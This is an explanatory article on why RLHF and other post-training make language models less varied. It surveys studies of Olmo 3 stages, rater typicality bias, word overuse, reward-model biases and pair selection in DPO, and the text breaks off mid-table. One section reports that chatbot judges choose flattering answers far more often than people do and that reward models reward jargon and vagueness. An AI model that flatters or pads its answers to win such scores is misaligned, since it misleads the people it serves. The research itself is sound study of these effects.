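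### A loss that OpenAI intended

Christiano thought that janus was right about the loss of entropy and that OpenAI had wanted it. Suppose a user asks whether something is true and the model's probability is 80%. A base model might answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. OpenAI wanted the tuned model to answer "probably" every time, which is a better answer and has zero entropy.

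He also thought that supervised fine-tuning accounted for almost all the differences janus had described, and that janus's broader conclusions about RLHF were based on little data. He guessed that fine-tuning largely teaches a model to stick to its single most likely answer. This fits the identical evasive paragraphs about bugs well, but not 97, which wasn't the base model's most likely number.

Christiano did see a defect in how RLHF handles requests like the one for a random number. The reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't directly reward giving a different number each time. He thought a model might eventually learn to randomise anyway, but that this could take orders of magnitude more labels.

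### The first controlled comparison

The forum debate was hampered because nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how it had trained its models. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem later in 2023 by training their own summarisers, so that they could compare a supervised model with the RLHF model made from it. They used a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated the work with OPT models of five sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

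They measured distinct n-grams for wording and embedding distance for meaning. They also used a third score for logical variety, in which a separate model checks whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other. More contradictions and fewer implications raise the score. These are the results for the largest OPT model:

| Variety of | Same post, supervised | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, supervised | Different posts, RLHF |
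|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When the largest RLHF model summarised one post 16 times, it wrote almost the same summary each time. Variety in wording and meaning fell substantially at every model size, though the logic score showed no meaningful difference for LLaMA. So in this task RLHF reduced variety beyond what supervised fine-tuning had already done, which Conjecture's post had doubted.

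The evidence that RLHF makes summaries of different posts resemble each other is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues believe they are the first to demonstrate this effect rigorously, but their evidence is mainly a small gap in the LLaMA results. Among the OPT models, the gap in variety of meaning was 0.10 at the smallest size and disappeared at the largest.

The KL argument fit the results poorly here too, since outputs for the same prompt became less varied as Kirk and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 1. In theory, a large enough penalty should keep the model close to the supervised one, which was far more varied. The runs with a high β therefore probably stopped well short of the theoretical optimum.

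The contractors who compared the summaries followed a list of criteria for a good summary, and a short Reddit post has a limited number of good summaries. Part of the loss of variety may therefore be the kind that Christiano considered intended. Kirk and colleagues say that variety matters less for summarising than for a chatbot.

The researchers also looked at models trained to follow general instructions, where variety would matter more, and found no meaningful difference in variety between the supervised and RLHF versions. They suspect their measures are at fault, because these suit short texts better than the longer answers these models give. RLHF models also tend to write more, which distorts the scores.

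Another possible explanation is that the "before RLHF" model was already about as narrow as an RLHF model. For this test, Kirk and colleagues used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project, whose supervised model had learned by imitating answers from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model.

None of these experiments tested graders who prefer unusual writing. Conjecture found that RLHF doesn't always collapse answers that a base model would vary, while Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of variety when graders rewarded ordinary quality. Because Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with a supervised model, their results don't show how much variety the base model had, or whether Christiano was right that most of the change happens before RLHF.

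Later studies, such as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measure each step of tuning separately. Researchers have also looked at meaning as well as tokens, as the commenter suggested. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and variety of meaning and style fell with it. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that Mohammadi found similar drops in token entropy and variety under RLHF in 2024. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that in the Olmo 3 family of models, variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell.

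## Olmo 3: where variety is lost and where it grows

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of tuning, so outsiders can see what each stage contained, which they had to guess for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras compared 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters.

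The researchers gave the models 15 tasks, including summaries, maths problems, programs and stories. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. They measured the variety among those 16 answers with distinct n-grams (corrected for length), embedding distance, the Vendi score and a logic score similar to the one Kirk and colleagues used for summaries.

### One base model, three kinds of training

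The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They were then trained with DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that had no KL penalty and rewarded answers a program could check. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring, so their scores cover only the final answers.

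The Instruct models answer directly. Their supervised stage started from the Think model after its own supervised stage, rather than from the base model, and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The models then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs, some of which a GPT model had judged, followed by the same kind of reinforcement learning.

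The developers trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO first. They used rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mix.

No stage of Olmo 3's training rewarded unusual writing, as far as Karouzos and colleagues describe it, so the results can't directly test the argument about bored graders. They do show how ordinary tuning affects each kind of variety, and therefore how much a more adventurous grader would have to undo.

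### Where the loss falls

The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three methods in the same order, but lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. The Think model imitated two related teachers that give similar answers, so it had little variety left to lose before DPO began.

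The −38 for Instruct compares it with the base model, but this stage started from a model with only 38% of the base's variety and raised that to 62%. Embedding distance went up on 13 of the 15 tasks. So supervised fine-tuning made a model's answers more varied without any reward for variety. The broader set of sources is a plausible reason, although Karouzos and colleagues point out that retraining a collapsed model on anything new may account for some of the recovery.

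DPO then removed more than a third of Instruct's remaining variety, compared with about a tenth of Think's. The two models trained on different preference pairs as well as different supervised data, and nobody has trained both on the same pairs, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed to this gap. The two models finished within four points of each other, so the data seems to have affected when they lost variety much more than how much they lost overall.

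Later stages sometimes added variety. DPO raised Instruct's variety score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. That one task accounts for about half of Instruct's average loss of variety in the last stage. For Think, reinforcement learning restored a little variety of meaning, mainly on code and summaries, while wording became more uniform on nearly every task. Since a checkable reward scores all right answers equally, whether variety rises or falls probably depends on the starting model and the details of training.

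The 93% for RL-Zero is weaker evidence in favor of reinforcement learning than it looks, because these models had mostly not changed much. Their first answers on GSM8K were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Variety and quality clearly rose together in one case, the RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions. On IFEval, a test with checkable instructions such as a required format, it met all the requirements of a prompt 60% of the time, up from 45% for the base model. Its embedding distance on that test rose from 0.35 to 0.40, and the effective number of different answers among correct ones rose from 3.2 to 3.9. The logic score fell, so not every measure agrees, but rewarding correct answers was enough to widen the range of meaning here. This could happen if many of the right answers were ones the base model rarely wrote, which is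 the condition under which output entropy begins to rise.

### More varied words, more similar stories

The result that bears most closely on the argument comes from creative writing. These are the scores on WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit:

| Model | Wording | Meaning | Vendi score | Wins against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
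| Think, after DPO | 0.83 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 0.33 | 0.55 | 7.0 | 52.4% |

By the Vendi score, sixteen stories from the base model amount to about seven different ones, while sixteen from the finished Think model amount to fewer than three. But the Think model's stories use a much wider range of words and phrases, so anyone who measured only wording would conclude that tuning had more than tripled the model's variety.

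Both changes happened mostly during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was imitating examples and no grader was scoring its answers. DPO made both changes slightly larger.

Part of the rise in wording variety probably comes from less repetition rather than a larger stock of phrases. The base model's score of 0.23 is very low, and base models often get stuck in loops when sampled at a low temperature. A 400-word story that repeats one 20-word sentence twenty times contains only about 20 distinct word pairs out of 399. If the base model wrote stories like that, tuning could have raised the score a great deal just by stopping the loops.

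The fall in variety of meaning also needs some caution. The embedding model that Karouzos and colleagues used cuts off text after 384 word pieces by default, but the stories averaged about 700 words. If they kept that default, the score mostly reflects the stories' openings and could miss differences in how they end.

The logic score barely changed, from 1.16 for the base model to 1.12 for Think. A score above 1 means that the stories contradict each other more than they agree. Stories that contradict each other can still be very similar. For example, a boiler might narrate two ghost stories, accusing the butler in one and the cook in the other.

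GPT-4.1-mini judged the stories by comparing one from the tuned model with one from the base model. A base model is a weak opponent, so the tuned model's 97% win rate doesn't show that its stories are especially good. Each comparison also left out the tuned model's other fifteen stories, so their sameness didn't count against the model.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without their written-out reasoning, to test whether it was causing the sameness. For stories, embedding distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, less than half the base model's. They conclude that suppressing the reasoning doesn't bring variety back on any task. But summaries seem to be an exception in their own scores, where embedding distance roughly doubled on two of the three summarising tasks and rose on the third. The summaries also got worse. For one set of news articles, the judge preferred Think's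 summary to the reference summary 98% of the time with the reasoning and 50% without it.

### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

Wrong answers add unwanted variety, so Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance twice for six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. If tuning had only removed mistakes, the distance among correct answers would have stayed the same.

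Variety usually fell. The paper attributes 83% of the loss on IFEval to narrowing among correct answers, and 57% to 64% on the maths tasks. The share was much smaller on two programming tests, at 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The published average scores don't reproduce all of these shares (they give about 65% for the Think model on MBPP), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad finding that only some of the loss was useful.

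The narrowing makes it less useful to ask a model the same maths question many times and take the most frequent answer, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 attempts, this raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%. Think had less room to improve, but its answers were also so alike that taking the most frequent one rarely corrected a mistake.

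Stories have no correct answers to check against, so this method can't tell which of the stories that tuning suppressed were good. Some of the base model's seven kinds of story must have been poor, given how often it lost the comparisons. The earlier example with fresh and nonsense answers has the same problem.

### Would a higher temperature have helped?

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. At the recommended settings, the base model's stories score 0.36 for variety of wording and 0.59 for variety of meaning. Compared with these scores, variety of wording rises less but still more than doubles, and variety of meaning falls slightly more. Across all tasks, sampling at 0.6 lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average, much less than the 62% that Think lost in its first stage.

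They didn't run the tuned models at 1.0, so we can't tell from their results how much variety a higher temperature would have restored. There's some reason to expect little useful variety from it. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models, including some from the Olmo 3 family. They took possible next tokens at a point in a text, let the model finish the text after each one, and had a language model judge whether the result was acceptable. Acceptable tokens turned up far down the model's ranking, mixed in with bad ones. Raising the temperature moved probability away from the top-ranked tokens, but much of it went to bad tokens.

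Dropping unlikely tokens altogether doesn't solve this, because the losses multiply. If a cut-off strict enough to keep out nonsense also discards a tenth of the acceptable continuations at each of 50 steps, only about half a percent of the acceptable texts can still appear. Even recent models have the problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when someone asks it for a random city.

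A more serious limit is that Karouzos and colleagues studied only one family of models at one size. Other developers train their models on different data, and if the data determines where variety disappears, the percentages for Olmo 3 won't apply to those models.

### Programs seem to show the opposite

In an early abstract, Shypula and colleagues suggested nearly the reverse of the Olmo 3 result. They reported that preference tuning made answers less varied in form but preserved their variety of content, and produced more distinct answers of good quality. In the later version of the paper, they limit this contrast between form and content to programs. For stories, they found much the same pattern as in Olmo 3.

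They compared base, supervised and preference-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, collecting 32 answers per prompt. The story prompts were 100 ideas from the same Reddit collection. A language model rated the quality of each story and how much pairs of stories overlapped. These are the scores, out of 100, for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, given no example answers in the prompt:

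| Model | Quality | Wording | Variety of content | Variety weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 96.4 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Supervised | 59 | 98.5 | 60 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 89 | 98.8 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91 | 99.1 | 25 | 19.0 |

Wording became slightly more varied at each stage, while content became much less varied. The last column shows how a measure that includes quality can hide this loss of variety in content. For each pair of stories, it multiplies the quality of both by how different they are. Between the supervised model and the one trained by reinforcement learning, the quality part grew about 2.4-fold and variety of content fell to about 41% of its former level, so the score barely changed.

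Shypula and colleagues report that preference-tuned models beat supervised ones on this weighted score for stories, but the individual scores they publish make that doubtful. In 12 comparisons between a supervised model and the DPO version made from it, with the same prompt format, the DPO version scored higher in only six. The improvement over base models is much clearer and comes from the stories being better.

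For programs, the score is the effective semantic diversity described earlier, which counts distinct working programs. The 108 programming prompts described the input, such as a list of number quadruples, but left the program's purpose open. Suppose 10 of a supervised model's 32 programs run, and all 10 do different things. If 24 of a tuned model's 32 programs run and do 15 different things, the tuned model scores 15/32 and the supervised model scores 10/32, even though the tuned model's working programs repeat each other more.

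This is roughly what happened. Among the programs that ran, those from preference-tuned models were less varied in what they did, but no longer clearly less varied in wording or syntax. This pattern is closer to the one in the Olmo 3 stories than the headline result suggests.

The tasks explain much of the remaining difference. MBPP and HumanEval specify what a program must do, so a program that behaves differently is usually wrong, while under Shypula and colleagues' open prompts it can be another valid answer. The wording of code also has less reason to become more varied as the code improves. On both MBPP and HumanEval, the Olmo 3 Think model's wording was less varied than the base model's, whereas in stories it was more varied.

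### Keeping the base model's range

If narrow training data causes much of the loss, changing only the data should change the variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, using equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote stories with less varied topics. Karouzos and colleagues could only observe such a link between models that also differed in other ways.

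Springer and colleagues then tried to keep the base model's range without collecting broader data. Their idea is that an answer involves a choice of what to write about and a way of writing it, and that fine-tuning should change only the second. In symbols, the model they want is

p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and z a short description of its content. The sum runs over all possible descriptions. R is how often the base model would choose each description, and Q is how the fine-tuned model writes once it has one. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces both, so a model that learns to write a tidy fairy tale also learns how often the fairy tales in its training data are about a girl in a cottage.

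To keep the two apart, they used another language model to tag each pretraining passage with things like its topic, its setting and the people in it. During fine-tuning, the model saw a prompt, then tags, then the answer, but the training penalised errors only in the answer, so it did not directly train the model to choose different tags. When someone asks the finished model for a story, it writes its own tags first and then a story to match. In one example, it chose Baghdad as the location and wrote about a woman named Amira. A model with ordinary fine-tuning began its story with "a young girl named Alice who had a heart as vast as the ocean".

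They trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and asked each for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge labelled the stories on eight features, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. At the largest size, the average was 8.56 for an ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the tags. The new method kept about 85% of the variety that ordinary fine-tuning removed, compared with 73% and 56% at the smaller sizes.

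The starting model matters here too. The largest model trained on tagged text scored 8.27 before fine-tuning, so its score did not fall compared with its own base. It also did about as well as the ordinary model on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its stories were much more varied at the same level of judged quality.

Both halves of the method were necessary. When Springer and colleagues added tags only at the fine-tuning stage, the stories were nearly as uniform as after ordinary fine-tuning. The same happened when they trained a model with tags but had it write without them, and the 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 7.01 in that test. Most of the variety that remains after fine-tuning comes from the model's choice of tags.

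For the argument about graders, this is evidence that better writing and a wide range of content can coexist in one model without anyone rewarding unusual stories. But the models were small, the method requires tagging the pretraining text, and the researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning could still narrow such a model if its rewards favoured the stories that came from certain tags. Springer and colleagues also found that the gap in variety between base and tuned models grows with size in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, because larger base models told more varied stories and larger tuned models told less varied ones. It is unknown whether tags would close that gap in a model of 70 billion parameters.

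## What raters reward: the typicality measurement

The argument about bored graders holds only if the typicality weight α is negative. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from existing ratings of chatbot answers and found it was positive. This is the most direct evidence against the argument, but the ratings were mostly of answers to requests for help, and part of the effect may be a preference for competent writing.

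Zhang and colleagues base their prediction partly on the mere-exposure effect (people like things more after meeting them repeatedly) and processing fluency (people tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better). They also cite schema congruity theory, which predicts that people are less critical of information that fits what they already believe.

The mere-exposure effect could make graders like a chipper style more as they read more answers written in it, though they might become irritated after hundreds. The estimate of α can't show which happens, because the regression used to calculate it doesn't account for how much each grader had already read.

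### The regression

In HelpSteer, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, people gave each answer separate ratings for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then computed how probable each answer was under the base versions of two large models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A long answer is nearly always less probable than a short one, simply because it multiplies more probabilities together. They therefore used the average log-probability per token, written ℓ here, and fitted a logistic regression:

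P(A rated more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)))

If α is zero, typicality makes no difference and each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect is moderate. The published odds ratios imply that the gap in ℓ between paired answers had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With a gap of that size, the likelier answer's tokens are on average about 1.8 times as probable as the other's, and the likelier answer has roughly a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

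Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor. This lowered α to 0.46 and 0.49, but typicality still predicted helpfulness after allowing for correctness.

### Four more sets of ratings

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so for four of them Zhang and colleagues counted how often the preferred answer was also the more likely one under a base model. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and used five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

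| Dataset | Who labelled it | Preferred answer was likelier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork | People and models | 58.8–61.7% |

The paper describes these rates as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but the lowest is only 1.6 points above it. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so that result could be due to chance. Only two of the four datasets consist entirely of human ratings.

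The counts also don't control for quality. If better answers tend to be more probable, raters will prefer the more probable answer more than half the time, even if they don't care about typicality.

Graders showed the weakest preference for likely text on the Reddit summaries, the task where Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of variety. The preference apparently doesn't have to be strong to cause such a loss.

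### Typical or just well written

Two equally correct answers can differ a lot in quality. One explanation of how to bake bread may be clear and well ordered, while another rambles, repeats itself and breaks off mid-sentence. A base model assigns the unfinished sentence a low probability and raters find it unhelpful, so the regression counts their dislike of it as a preference for typical text.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the less likely answer is garbled in 60 of 200 pairs, and raters choose the likelier one in 54 of those. In the other 140 pairs both answers are competent, and raters choose the likelier one in only 63, or 45%. Raters therefore choose the likelier answer in 117 of the 200 pairs, or 58.5%. That is about what the regression predicts for a gap of one standard deviation, even though these raters prefer the less typical answer when both are competent. Sixty garbled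 answers is probably too many, because matching on correctness would remove some of the worst ones, but a smaller share would still push the estimate of α upwards.

Length could have a similar effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that in human votes on chatbot answers, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. A base model usually predicts later tokens better because it has more context, so longer answers will often have a higher average log-probability. The regression has no term for length, so some of α may reflect a preference for longer answers.

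Larger base models generally agreed with the graders more often. Zhang and colleagues present this as a stronger typicality bias, which makes sense if larger models measure typicality better. But larger models may also be better at telling good writing from bad, which would produce the same pattern.

The regression also assumes that the effect of typicality is linear on the log-odds scale, so it can't detect a preference for moderately typical text over both gibberish and clichés. Readers with that preference could easily produce a positive α if the dataset has more clumsy answers than clichéd ones.

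Even a clean estimate from HelpSteer might not apply to fiction. Someone who asks how to reset a router probably wants the usual explanation in the usual words. The argument about bored graders is most plausible for stories, poems and essays, where many answers are equally good and readers care about voice.

### From tokens to whole answers

The number 0.57 can't go straight into the formula for the sharpening exponent, γ = 1 + α/β. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. For answers that are all T tokens long, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent becomes

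γ = 1 + α/(βT)

The table gives γ for α = 0.57, assuming that the reward model scores answers on the same scale as the regression and that tuning starts from the base model.

| Length of answer | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, such as a joke | 1.57 | 29.5 |
| 200 tokens | 1.06 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 tokens, such as a short story | 1.01 | 1.57 |

Without the correction, the exponent would be 12.4 at the higher β and 571 at the lower one, whatever the length.

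Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power is roughly like dividing the sampling temperature by that power. For a 200-token answer at β = 0.05, the measured bias has about the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95, which few readers would notice. The effect is much larger for a short joke, or when the penalty is very weak. If graders of jokes have a similar α, their preference for typical text could help explain why tuned models keep telling the same joke, but it explains much less of the sameness among long stories.

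### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuned models keep much of their base model's variety, and that a different prompt can bring it out. When asked for a joke about coffee, a model gives the most typical joke. If the prompt instead asks for five jokes with the probability of each, the model gives a typical list, which contains different jokes.

After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Llama 3.1 70B was tested on writing poems. The embedding distance between its poems was 23.8% of the base model's when it was asked for one poem at a time, and 66.8% when it was asked for a list with probabilities.

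The probabilities themselves may not matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this prompt did about as well as a plain request to list all possible answers, or worse. Their measure adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the best possible total. For 50 answers from GPT-4o to open-ended questions, the original version of the prompt scored 7.3% and the plain list request scored 11.0%. The original version puts its instructions in the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. When Liu and colleagues moved the plain list request there, it also scored 7.3%.

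Zhang and colleagues' own human raters saw a benefit from the probabilities for poems and stories, but hardly any for jokes. On a variety scale from 1 to 4, single jokes scored 1.83, a plain list of jokes 2.93, and a list with probabilities 3.01.

Both kinds of list show that a tuned model can write answers that it rarely gives by default. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that prompting is not enough to fix sameness and that developers need to change the training. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this and report that prompting reliably raises measured variety. Still, a list is easier to vary than repeated single requests, because each joke in it can depend on the ones before, while a thousand people who each ask for one joke may still get the same one.

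### Original poems and pleasant poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) had crowdworkers compare pairs of four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, generated by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two tuned versions. The workers chose the more original poem, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. Each question was a separate task, so that asking about originality wouldn't influence the answers about preference. For each topic and question there were 15 poems, five from each model, and 60 comparisons.

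The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, although its poems had a median preference rank of only 10.5 out of 15. Preference had an average rank correlation of −0.08 with originality and 0.34 with pleasantness.

These raters seem to have been roughly indifferent to originality. The study was small, with each poem appearing in about eight comparisons, and a correlation of −0.08 could easily have arisen by chance. The result is poor evidence that people dislike original poems, but it also gives no support to the idea that they reward originality.

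The base model's poems were probably also rougher. One opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and goes on to tell neurotransmitters to go insane. Raters may have liked the originality and disliked the clumsiness, and those reactions could have cancelled out. To test this, someone would have to compare original and conventional poems of equal skill.

Raters' indifference wouldn't make a model more varied, because tuning keeps the ratio between the probabilities of equally scored answers. Raters also like pleasant poems, so tuning would move the model towards those. This probably narrows the output, since West and Potts observe that the tuned models' poems seem to share a style.

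### Words the base model rarely used

Raters' preference for typical answers doesn't explain why tuned models overuse certain words. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. The adjective "nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. If tuning only made the base model's likely words more likely, a rare word like this would tend to become even rarer.

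Juzek and Ward suspected that graders slightly prefer overused words and that training magnifies the preference. To test this, they had the tuned model write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. From these they chose 30 pairs of nearly equal length, with many overused words in one version and few in the other. Most of the 400 people they recruited to compare the versions were in Africa, because AI companies often hire their graders in poorer countries. In the 4,039 ratings left after careless participants were excluded, people chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

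The evidence for this preference is weaker than the paper suggests. A simple test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair got about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They call its result highly significant, but the statistic they report tests whether the rate differs from 0%, rather than from 50%, which would mean no preference. The model's output implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

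If the preference is real, it complicates both sides' arguments. The graders would be rewarding words the base model rarely used, which amounts to a negative α for those words. But they would reward the same words in every answer, so the tuned model would replace one set of stock words with another.

Graders may not be the whole explanation. The tuned Llama model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which the Olmo 3 results show can change a model's writing substantially. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has linked instruction tuning to overused words, but their comparison can't rule out instruction tuning as a cause.

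### When readers start to notice

In the same experiment, however, people seemed bored by the word "nuanced". They chose the version with more overused words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out, as "delve" does for readers who associate it with chatbots. They had already excluded any version containing "delve" or one of 20 other notorious words, partly because of the backlash against such words.

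So people may like a polished word until they recognise it as a chatbot habit. That would fit both the mere-exposure effect and the complaint about tired readers, since familiarity would help at first and hurt later. But Juzek and Ward noticed the difference only after collecting the data, and only about a quarter of the pairs contained the word (inferred from the averages). They say the interpretation needs more data.

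The participants also had little time to get tired, since each saw 25 pairs in one sitting. A grader who does this work for months, or an editor who reads machine-written submissions every day, might react differently. Because the experiment showed the pairs in random order, comparing participants' early and late choices could still reveal a small version of the effect.

### What the reward model adds

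Even if graders did prefer fresh writing, the reward model might reward other qualities. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with five features common in machine-written answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and ideally they differed only in that feature.

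For each habit, the researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority view. They compared these majorities with the choices of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. The models' choices differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from it more than half the time. On average, the five habits correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) and clearly positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

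The chatbot judges were especially biased toward flattery. They chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Part of the explanation seems to be in the training data. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training set contained jargon, human graders had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon had a lower correlation with human preference in the controlled pairs. Graders may therefore have liked something that tended to come with jargon, such as expertise, while the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. The positive α in HelpSteer could have a similar origin. Graders may choose clear and competent answers that happen to be typical, and a reward model trained on their ratings may then learn to give typical text higher scores even when it is no clearer or more competent. If so, a language model fine-tuned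 with that reward model would write less varied text, even though no grader wanted that.

Machine graders often have the same preferences as people, but stronger. In *From Lists to Emojis*, both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold type and lists, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. Companies increasingly use language models as graders, so a preference that is mild in people could have a much larger effect on the tuned model.

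Reward models are also easy to influence, which could help someone who wanted to reward fresh writing. *From Lists to Emojis* removed all answers containing lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model was neutral about lists, choosing the version with a list 51% of the time. The paper then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose the version with a list 77.5% of the time.

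Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar method to remove unwanted preferences. They added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated habit and the preferred answer didn't. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test barely changed. The correction worked best for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery. The models hadn't been favouring those habits more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

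In principle, a developer could do the same with stock phrasing by pairing a clichéd answer with a fresh version of it. But deleting a bullet point leaves the rest of an answer unchanged, while rewriting a clichéd paragraph also changes its length, clarity and tone. The reward model could learn to reward any of these differences instead of the fresh phrasing.

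## Preference pairs chosen for rarity in creative writing

A developer can also leave the graders' taste alone and change which pairs of answers the model learns from. This is easy to do with DPO, which learns only from pairs. Given a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r to the same prompt, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log [π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each ratio compares an answer's probability under the model being tuned with its probability under the starting model. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more than the rejected one, or loses less. Apart from the label "chosen", the formula contains nothing about how good either answer is, and nothing about the other answers the model could have written. Whoever picks the pairs therefore has a lot of control over what the model learns.

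When developers build pairs from a model's own output, they usually sample several answers, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst.

### The rarest good answer against the commonest bad one

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss but changes how the pairs are picked. Its method, DivPO, puts sampled answers that score near the top into one group and those that score near the bottom into another. It then takes the rarest answer in the top group as "chosen" and the most common answer in the bottom group as "rejected". A setting called ρ determines how far each group extends, as a share of the gap between the best and worst scores.

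Suppose a model writes six ghost stories, with these invented scores:

| Story | Score | Rarity (1 = most common) |
|---|---|---|
| A widow hears footsteps upstairs | 9.0 | 1 |
| A girl finds a diary in the attic | 8.5 | 3 |
| The boiler tells the story | 7.5 | 4 |
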